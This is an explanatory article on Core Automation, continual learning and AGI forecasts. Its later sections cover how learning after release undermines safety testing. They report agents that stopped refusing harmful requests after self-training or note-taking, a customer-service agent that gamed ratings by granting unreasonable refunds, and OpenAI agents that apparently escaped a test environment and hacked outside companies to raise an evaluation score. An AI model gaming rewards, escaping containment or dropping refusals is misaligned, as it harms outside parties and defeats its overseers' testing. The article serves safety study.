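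The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. On a problem of this kind, it very likely hit several dead ends in that time, so the result is good evidence that it could get unstuck. It is less clear how often it did so without help, because a researcher can save a great deal of work by rejecting one bad idea at the right moment. The result also concerns a single project, so it can't show whether attacking this signature scheme would make the model better at attacking the next one.

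*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closest to testing learning from failure. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. On each task, Jaffe and Sherburn compared the model with the best attempt by any of 24 experts. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

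The trend matters for judging Tworek's claim. Nine months before the study came out in October, when he gave his interviews, three fewer doublings would put the best model at roughly

$$\frac{2.3}{2^3} \approx 0.29$$

times the efficiency of the best expert. His description of current models may therefore have been fair in January and out of date by the autumn.

*TasteVal* is also better evidence against Sutton than the mathematics is. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that mathematics and board games are special because their rules are known in advance, and Lean does reliably apply each step of a proof. He thinks AI's main missing ability is learning how an unfamiliar world works and then planning with that knowledge. Nobody can predict from rules alone how a change to a training method will turn out, so a model that chooses good experiments has to form expectations, see where they were wrong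 and choose again.

Even so, Opus 5.5 may have chosen experiments efficiently without learning from them. It was trained on a great deal of writing about AI research, so it may have started with better guesses than the experts did. Comparing its first experiments with its later ones would help separate prior knowledge from learning. The study also scored separate tasks, so it doesn't show that the model became a better researcher from one task to the next.

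By December, then, models had gotten unstuck on hard problems in fields where they could check their work. They did it with notes, stored proofs and the results of experiments, so Tworek's assumption that this would take lasting learning looks weaker. These results don't address his complaint about retention. All four come from technical fields with good records and fairly clear measures of success, so they offer little evidence about Patel's video editors.

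### What the forecasters mean by AGI

Two co-founders of Google DeepMind made forecasts about AGI late in the year. Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term for an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of thinking that people typically can.

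| Person | What he expects | When |
|---|---|---|
| Tworek, January 2026 | AGI, which must be able to get unstuck | Probably by 2029 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | A "country of geniuses" that match Nobel Prize winners and can use a computer as people do | About 50% within one to three years, 90% within ten |
| Pachocki, April 2026 | A fully automated AI researcher | March 2028, as a target |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
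| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |

The dates are close together, but the systems are quite different. Pachocki's automated researcher could meet its target without being able to edit a video or run a shop. Amodei's geniuses would be far better than most people at science, while Legg's minimal AGI would need only typical human ability, but across a very wide range of tasks. Amodei also has some doubts about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

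A forecast that AGI will arrive soon isn't evidence that continual learning is unnecessary. Tworek and Amodei both expect AGI soon, Tworek because he thinks researchers will solve continual learning, and Amodei because he thinks AGI may not require it and that researchers will probably solve it anyway.

The definitions used by Hassabis and Legg seem to require some form of continual learning, since getting better at an unfamiliar job over several months is an ordinary human ability. But these definitions describe what a system can do, not where it stores what it learns. A model that became a good video editor by keeping excellent notes would meet them as well as one that changed its weights. Any definition that covers the full range of human abilities therefore includes continual learning in this broad sense, and Sutskever is right to insist on it. The claim that the learning must take place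 in the weights is a hypothesis, and the results of 2026 have made it less likely for technical work than it seemed in January.

Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what was known in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Einstein published a version with the wrong equations in 1913 and defended it for about two years before giving it up. A system that took a similar route would have to abandon a theory it had put a lot of work into, without an answer key or a Lean program to check which theory of gravity was true. If it succeeded with fixed weights and good notes, Tworek's case for a new way of learning would be much weaker.

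## What is Core Automation trying to build?

Tworek founded Core Automation to work on the kind of learning he thinks AI lacks. The San Francisco company wants to replace the transformer and the way developers train it, and to automate as much of its own research as it can. It reportedly raised $100 million in spring 2026 and was looking for up to $500 million more in August. By early December there was no public sign that it had closed the second round, released a model or published a technical paper. The case for its methods still rests on Tworek's arguments and other people's experiments.

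### From the first pitch to the August filing

Tworek's search for funding became public within weeks of his departure from OpenAI. In January, The Information's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher’s Startup Targets Up to $1 Billion in Funding* said the goal was a new type of AI. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, which relays more of that report, Tworek wanted $500 million to $1 billion to build models that need 100 times less data and learn continuously from experience. His long-term plans ranged from industrial automation to "self-replicating factories" and terraforming planets.

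Core Automation launched publicly in April, saying it would build "the most automated AI lab in the world", The Decoder reported. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Ex-OpenAI VP Launches Core Automation*, citing Business Insider, names Joanne Jang, a former general manager at OpenAI, as another founder. Axios reports that the company has also hired significant talent from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some of these people may share Tworek's view that the large labs neglect new methods, though early shares in a new company are also a good reason to move.

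In May, The Decoder's *AI money keeps flowing as Deepseek plans record raise* reported that Core Automation had raised $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion, with Nvidia among its backers. Weeks later, the company was seeking a valuation of around $4 billion. The article dates the company's founding to six weeks earlier, but that is probably the launch date, since Tworek was already raising money for it in January. Sacra's *Core Automation* (2026), a profile for investors, names Spark Capital and Accel as other backers and puts the new round at $300 million to $500 million.

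On 13 August, Axios reported that Core Automation had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to raise up to $500 million. The filing is the only official document behind any of these figures. US companies that sell shares privately usually file a Form D, which is due within 15 days of the first sale and lists the amount sold separately from the amount on offer. If Core Automation filed after its first sale, at least one investor had already committed some money, but a company can also file before it sells anything.

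| 2026 | Sought | Reported as raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $500 million to $1 billion | Nothing yet | Not reported |
| Spring | | $100 million | $1 billion |
| May | $300 million to $500 million | Nothing yet | About $4 billion, as a target |
| August | Up to $500 million | Nothing further | Not reported |

Adding up the sums sought could count the same money twice. The May and August figures have the same upper limit and probably describe the same round, and the $100 million may have been a first instalment of what Tworek wanted in January.

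The $4 billion valuation is also weak evidence that the technology works. An investor who sees a 2% chance that the company will be worth $200 billion, and otherwise expects it to fail, would value it at

$$0.02 \times \$200 \text{ billion} = \$4 \text{ billion}$$

before allowing for the wait and for shares sold later. Such an investor can believe that Tworek is almost certainly wrong and still want to invest. Nvidia has a further reason, because Core Automation will need a lot of chips. Sacra points out that Nvidia often invests in companies that are likely to buy its hardware.

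### Did Tworek say that deep learning is finished?

The Decoder wrote in its report on the launch that Tworek thinks deep learning research "is done". Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. It includes transformers and nearly every continual learning method researchers have tried on language models. Taken literally, this would be a strange opinion for someone raising hundreds of millions of dollars to invent learning algorithms and network designs.

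The Decoder quotes only those two words, and the rest of the sentence could change their meaning. Tworek may have meant that the familiar research programme is finished, or that people will soon stop doing such research by hand. He almost certainly didn't mean that nothing was left to discover, because he had said in January that transformers could still improve.

He used a similar phrase that summer at an event on automated research. According to the host's newsletter, AGI House's *Jerry Tworek & Core Automation*, he said "the era of evals is done", referring to fixed tests of a model's abilities. He thought evals had helped for a while but real use was increasingly the better test. If he meant "done" the same way in April, he was saying that deep learning research had served its purpose and something else should follow. That claim is still strong, but much closer to what he said on the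 podcasts.

### A hundred times less data

The target of 100 times less data is the most specific of the company's aims, but it is incomplete without a standard of comparison. Let $D_{\text{old}}(q)$ be the amount of data a standard transformer needs to reach quality $q$ on some set of tasks, and $D_{\text{new}}(q)$ the amount the new system needs. Tworek's target is then

$$\frac{D_{\text{old}}(q)}{D_{\text{new}}(q)} \geq 100$$

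If the transformer needed 15 trillion pieces of text, the new system would have to match it with 150 billion. This ratio can vary greatly with the level of quality. A method might need one-hundredth as much data as a transformer to learn basic grammar, but half as much to reach the level of a leading model.

Which data the company counts also matters. A system built on somebody else's pretrained model might learn a new skill from 10 examples instead of 1,000. That would be useful, but the count would leave out the trillions of pieces of text used to train the original model. Training the new system from random weights would be a much stronger test.

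Flapping Airplanes, another new laboratory, estimates that people need 100,000 to 1,000,000 times less data than current models, according to The Decoder. By that estimate, a hundredfold improvement would still leave a model 1,000 to 10,000 times less efficient than a person. This makes Tworek's target look modest, since brains show that much larger gains are physically possible. But the comparison leaves out how evolution prepared the brain, which is why Dario Amodei doubts that the gap matters much.

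A training method that needs less data would not necessarily need less computing power. The computing power used in training depends roughly on the amount of data multiplied by the work done on each piece, so a method that used 100 times less data but did 100 times as much work on each piece would need about the same amount. It would still be valuable in robotics, or inside a single company, where more data may not exist.

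Core Automation has published no result that would show how close it is to this target.

### Learning after release, and a successor to the transformer

According to Sacra, Core Automation wants its systems to keep learning from real-world experience after customers start using them, instead of waiting for the lab to retrain them. The best evidence that this is possible comes from researchers outside the company, who have reduced forgetting, but only in models of modest size.

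The company also plans to develop learning algorithms that would go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, the two methods that made o1 possible. Replacing both is more ambitious than adding continual learning to an existing model. Tworek led the work on o1, so he knows the weaknesses of reinforcement learning as well as almost anyone, but finding a better method is much harder than recognizing those weaknesses.

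For the transformer's successor, the stated aim is an architecture that "scales better". This can mean that it makes fewer errors at every size, or that its errors fall faster as it gets more computing power. The second kind of improvement is worth more in the long run and is harder to demonstrate cheaply. Suppose that the avoidable error of a transformer, and that of a new design, depend on computing power $C$ like this:

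$$E_{\text{transformer}} = C^{-0.10}, \qquad E_{\text{new}} = 2\,C^{-0.15}$$

| Computing power (invented units) | Transformer's error | New design's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 million | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 billion | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The new design performs worse than the other below about a million units and better above that, so a laboratory that stopped after the small experiments would reject the better architecture. It could instead measure how quickly each design's error falls and extend the two lines, but a slight mistake in the slope would move the crossing point a long way. For example, if the new design's exponent were 0.14 instead of 0.15, the lines would cross at about 34 million units.

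This gives Tworek a good reason to raise so much money before he has anything to sell. But investors may be unable to tell a design that will never catch up from one that needs a larger test.

*The Age of Research Is Overrated. AI Engineering Is Winning* (TheSequence, 2026) argues that the next advances may come from the learning loop around the transformer rather than from replacing it. It notes that almost every leading model released in 2026 still contains a transformer, often with a mixture of experts. These releases show what companies could ship by July, so they are strong evidence about the near future but weaker evidence about designs no one has yet tested at full size. Even if the article is right, Core Automation could still pursue its plan to automate research, which doesn't depend on a new architecture.

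### A laboratory that automates its own research

According to Sacra, Core Automation wants to hand over to AI agents much of the work that people do at an ordinary AI laboratory: reading papers, designing experiments, writing code, evaluating results and deciding what to try next. A researcher gives an agent a repetitive task, such as setting up an experiment or finding a bug. People then review what worked and use their observations to build the next version of the agent. The company is its own first customer, and its human researchers still propose new hypotheses and choose architectures.

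Of the company's four aims, this one has the best evidence behind it, but most of that evidence comes from competitors. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* cites a TIME report that Claude writes 70% to 90% of the code used to develop Anthropic's future models. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.3-Codex helped to build itself. According to Sacra, Google DeepMind has used AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, to improve Google's own infrastructure. Becoming "the most automated AI lab in the world" will therefore be difficult, and Core Automation has not published a measure that would allow a comparison.

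*AutoLab* (2026) shows how uneven such agents were in early 2026. The benchmark gives models long research and engineering tasks, including 15 in system optimisation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.00 on a regex engine, a program that finds patterns in text, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.19. On a Fourier transform written in the programming language Rust, Opus 4.6 scored 0.00 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.52. Both models are now out of date, and Claude Opus 5.5 later chose AI experiments more efficiently than human experts. But a laboratory relying on a single agent that spring would have needed someone to catch its occasional complete failures.

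Checking may also limit how much automation can speed up research. If agents take over a share $a$ of the work and do it $s$ times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}$$

If agents did 80% of the work ten times as fast, research would go about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could only make it five times as fast, because people would still be doing the other 20% at their old speed.

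According to AGI House, Tworek's main point at the summer event was that agents would produce more ideas than people could inspect, so the bottleneck would move from generating work to verifying it. He had worked on Codex and o1, which both advanced in fields where a program could check the answer. It is much harder to check whether a new learning algorithm will still work at a thousand times the scale, and doing so takes chips as well as good judgement.

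Tworek prefers to test AI through real use, but as of May his company had no public product, so it could observe its systems only in its own research. That is a demanding test of an agent for AI research, but it provides little evidence of how a model would learn on the job in a hospital or a law firm.

Automation may also help less with the rest of the plan than with ordinary engineering. Today's agents learned from a literature that is largely about transformers, so they should be best at improving what it describes. They could still save Core Automation a great deal of work by building and testing its researchers' unusual ideas, though coming up with such ideas themselves would be a bigger step.

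### Other new laboratories

Several other new companies also doubt that more of the same will be enough, but they disagree about what is missing.

Flapping Airplanes is the closest to Core Automation in its approach to data. It has raised $180 million from GV, Sequoia and Index. The company is considering new loss functions, the formulas that measure a model's error during training, and may replace gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights to reduce that error. It is concentrating on research for now, with robotics, retail and science as possible uses later.

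Oak Lab, Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed's company, is the closest to Core Automation on continual learning. Sutton thinks language is only a small part of intelligence, which puts him further from the mainstream than Tworek, who built his career on language models. AMI Labs, co-founded by former Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, is pursuing world models.

Safe Superintelligence shows how long investors may be willing to wait. Ilya Sutskever started it in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, and had raised $1 billion by September, according to Sherwood News. A model that generalised as well as Sutskever wants would also need less data, so he and Tworek may be working on the same problem in different ways.

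Core Automation differs from these four in its emphasis on automating the research itself. Sacra considers Sakana AI Core Automation's closest small competitor, because Sakana is working on both automated research and alternatives to the standard transformer. Sakana has also published peer-reviewed work on research generated by AI, so outsiders can examine its record.

### Could a larger company copy it?

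Sacra's main worry is timing, because Core Automation needs current methods to reach diminishing returns before OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind adopt similar ideas, and before its own money runs out. Google already has a start through its work on Nested Learning.

The difference in computing power is enormous. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million would rent about 5,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a year, if the company spent nothing on salaries:

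$$\frac{\$100{,}000{,}000}{\$2 \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours}} \approx 5{,}700$$

With another $500 million it could rent about 34,000. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research and development had the equivalent of about 850,000 at the end of 2025. That is roughly 150 times as many as Core Automation could rent with its first round, and 25 times as many as it could rent after the second.

Still, 5,700 chips are enough for a serious experiment. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, and $100 million would buy 50 million, enough for about 18 such runs. Core Automation can't afford to explore as widely as OpenAI, and it probably can't train anything as large as OpenAI's best models. But it should be able to find out whether a new architecture competes with a good transformer at the scale of late-2024 models.

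Competitors might soon reproduce a successful result, as Tworek knows from how quickly DeepSeek followed o1 with its own reasoning model. Once people know something is possible, they can stop wasting time on the alternatives, and a researcher who changes jobs may bring the remaining details to a competitor.

Continual learning could be harder to copy than reasoning was, because a rival that reproduced the algorithm would still lack what the original system had learned from its users. A model that had worked at a hundred companies for a year might be much better than a fresh copy of the same design. But this advantage depends on having customers before rivals catch up. With the same algorithm and all of ChatGPT's users, OpenAI could collect experience far faster than a company just starting to sell.

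Tworek's best protection against competition from OpenAI may be the disagreement that led him to leave. Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki don't think a separate breakthrough in continual learning has to come first, and the more confident they are, the longer they will wait before moving many chips to an idea like his. That could give Core Automation time to build a lead. Publishing a convincing result would remove much of this protection, but without one the company may struggle to raise enough money for the larger tests.

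## What would continual learning change about safety testing?

Core Automation wants its systems to keep learning after release, which would disrupt how developers test for safety. Today, developers test a model before release and then leave its weights unchanged, so people use the same model that passed the tests. If the weights keep changing, the test results describe an earlier version of the model. Copies that learn from different customers will also become different from each other, so a result for one copy may not hold for another.

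Researchers have already seen models become less safe after learning from harmless work. Some of those models had fixed weights and learned only by keeping notes, so products on the market may have part of the same problem.

### What a test result covers

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies "loss of certification", rather than the computing power required, as the main drawback of learning after release. A model's benchmark scores, reports from testers who tried to make it misbehave, and any approval from an outside body all apply to one particular file. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos that if models keep learning, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore".

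Repeating the tests would be expensive, because the worst failures may be rare. If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ in each conversation, a test of $n$ conversations finds nothing with probability $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a developer needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln (1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations, that means about 30,000 test conversations. A fixed model needs to be tested only once. If 1,000 customers each have their own copy and every copy changes weekly, testing them all to this standard would take about 1.6 billion conversations a year. Testing a sample of the copies instead would reveal a change that affected most of them, but would probably miss a single copy that had gone wrong.

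A similar gap already exists for models whose weights anyone can download. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing power can remove such a model's safety training, and nothing ensures that anyone tests the modified copy before people use it. With continual learning, ordinary work would produce modified copies.

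### Narrow lessons with broad effects

A model can learn more than its trainers meant to teach. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

Training can change a model's behavior substantially. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the effects of training the language model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

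It doesn't happen to every model, though. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently across repeated training runs. Larger models were more susceptible. The bad behaviour appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the task, so stopping training earlier could often prevent it. In models trained on medical data, early stopping prevented untruthful answers from spreading in 67% of cases.

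This helps a company that trains a model once and chooses when to stop, but a model that learns on the job for years has no obvious stopping point. Its developers could stop each lesson early, but they would need to know when the model had learned it. A long run of similar cases at work might also have the same effect as overtraining.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) shows that a safeguard can fail as training continues. The method blocks some of the internal features involved in emergent misalignment, and it worked well during the first pass through the training data. When the researchers kept training under the same restriction, the misalignment returned, which a test run only after the first pass would have missed.

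### Agents that learned to stop refusing

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that improve themselves. One of them, SEAgent, does something close to what Tworek wants. It looks for its recent failures at using a computer, trains on the steps that caused them, and gradually gives itself harder tasks. After this training, it was less safe in most of the risk categories tested. It carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused, and it no longer avoided phishing websites.

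Other models in the study wrote their own programming problems and learned by solving them. The researchers measured the safety of two such models every 10 training steps for 200 steps, and it gradually declined even though the practice material contained nothing explicitly harmful. For one self-trained model, later safety training raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its starting level.

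Safety declined even when the weights stayed fixed. An agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs and saved the strategies it developed. When it used those notes, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

A simulated customer-service agent shows how identical copies might come to behave differently. It behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it was treating refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and it had become much less safe. Shao and colleagues used only ten test questions at each check, so the size of the drop in safety is uncertain, but the agent's logs support their explanation. A copy that never met that customer might have continued to behave well.

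Long contexts can make models less reliable, so the extra text might have caused some of this regardless of its content. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested that possibility in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026). They let agents with fixed weights collect notes from harmless tasks only, then gave the agents harmful tasks. In a control test, they replaced the notes with an equal length of extra system instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful web tasks that succeeded.

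| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the notes was clearly responsible. They described how to get things done and contained no examples of when to refuse, which made the agents more likely to act. Retrieving more notes at a time made this worse. In longer runs, none of the seven models tested returned to its original level of safety.

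Some of the decline in safety came from the agents becoming more competent. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In a household simulation, 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, happened mainly because the notes corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a task it had previously failed. An agent that fails at a harmful task looks safe in this kind of test, and any method that makes it more capable will remove that protection.

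Saving examples of refusals helped, but the agents then refused harmless requests too. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. These studies used models that are now out of date. Newer ones may handle their notes better, but developers would have to test a model together with the notes it has collected to know.

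### Repairs, batches and rollbacks

Learning could also make a model safer. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, argues that fixed systems aren't a safe alternative because, as the world changes, they either get worse or need people to step in, which has its own risks. A system that keeps learning might also adapt to a new safety rule without being retrained from scratch. A frozen model does go out of date, but developers can already replace it with a newer one that they have tested, so they don't have to choose between freezing a model for good and letting it change unsupervised.

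Training can quickly correct a model's behaviour or corrupt it. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but much of that effect came from a difference in answer length. When the researchers removed the difference, they could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. A repair might therefore not last if the model keeps learning.

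Developers could also filter out the training examples that cause the most safety drift, as *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proposes. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. If such predictions work more generally, developers could focus their tests on the behaviour most likely to change.

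The most practical safeguard is to collect lessons, train on them in batches and test each batch before release. *ContinualDrive* (2026) does this for software that plans a self-driving car's route. It shows that a common measure of forgetting, which compares the final score on a task with the score just after the model learned it, can miss a decline in performance. Suppose the software on the road scores 90 at roundabouts, training on roundabouts lowers this to 84, and it stays there. The measure gives 84 − 84 = 0, which indicates no forgetting, although the new version is six points worse than the one it would replace. The researchers found this pattern across 12 training runs with one planner, and they recommend judging every update against the version already in use. *Thomson* (2026) applies the same principle to language models and includes safety in the comparison.

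Developers could test each batch on realistic cases too. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes having a new model answer real conversations from an earlier period, counting its failures to predict how often it will fail after release, and then checking that prediction against actual use. Real conversations also give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. The method would suit weekly updates to one shared model much better than updates to a thousand private copies, because each copy would have too few conversations to reveal a rare problem.

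If a bad update gets through, the developer can restore the previous version, provided it kept one. A rollback also discards any good lessons in the update, and it can't reverse a refund or a leak that has already happened. Notes are easier to repair, since someone could read the customer-service agent's memory and delete the entry about refunds, but nobody knows how to reliably find the equivalent of that entry in a model's weights.

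Updating the weights in batches would give up some of what Tworek wants, because a model updated every Friday can't use Monday's lesson on Tuesday. The model could keep notes between updates, and developers could train the most useful lessons into the weights after testing. It would still learn more slowly than people do, but developers would have a definite version to test.

### How fast should AI improve AI?

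Core Automation also plans to automate its own research. If AI systems design their successors, new versions may arrive faster than people can test them. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they are asking for preparation, not a slowdown now.

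The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen signed, though their main goal at OpenAI is to build an automated researcher. According to the letter, every company is under pressure not to slow down alone, which explains how they could sign while pursuing that goal.

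A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents did this to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

The signatories disagree about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments they left with their signatures. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the new tools wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the system voluntarily before the government stepped in.

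Dario Amodei made a more specific proposal in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but calls for a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. After a company trains a model with significantly greater capabilities, it would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait.

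Critics calculated how much time this would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the delay to three milestones:

| Milestone | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
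| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days |

The longer wait is 60 to 90 days in Lifland's estimates and 60 days in Gould and Bostock's. The total delay can exceed a single wait because the rule applies to each new model, but it doesn't grow by the full wait every time, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but both rely on forecasting models from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so they aren't independent.

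Lifland likes the idea of a waiting period but wants a longer one, along with a pause in AI research while governments negotiate. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) is much harsher about the 14 days. It compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop, not slow down a little. Even a short wait would give testers time with a new model before it influenced the next one, a benefit that the forecasts of delay don't measure.

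Continual learning would make Amodei's rule harder to apply, because the waiting period starts when a company has trained a new model. Suppose a system improves by 1% a day. No single day's improvement would count as significant, but after 60 days the system would be 82% better ($1.01^{60} \approx 1.82$). If every small improvement restarted the waiting period, the system could never complete it. A workable rule would have to compare the current system with the last version that completed the waiting period, as *ContinualDrive* compares each update with the software on the road.

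It's unclear whether such a rule would cover a company as small as Core Automation. The company's plan also keeps people involved in the research, so it falls well short of the extreme case that worries Amodei, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding.

Neither Tworek nor Core Automation appears to have published a safety policy or explained how they would test a system that keeps learning. His most relevant public remarks come from the summer event on automated research. AGI House's account of the conversation opens with the line "There is no way to outsource your understanding." He was talking about whether research results are correct, but a company that automates its research will also need people who understand its models' behaviour.
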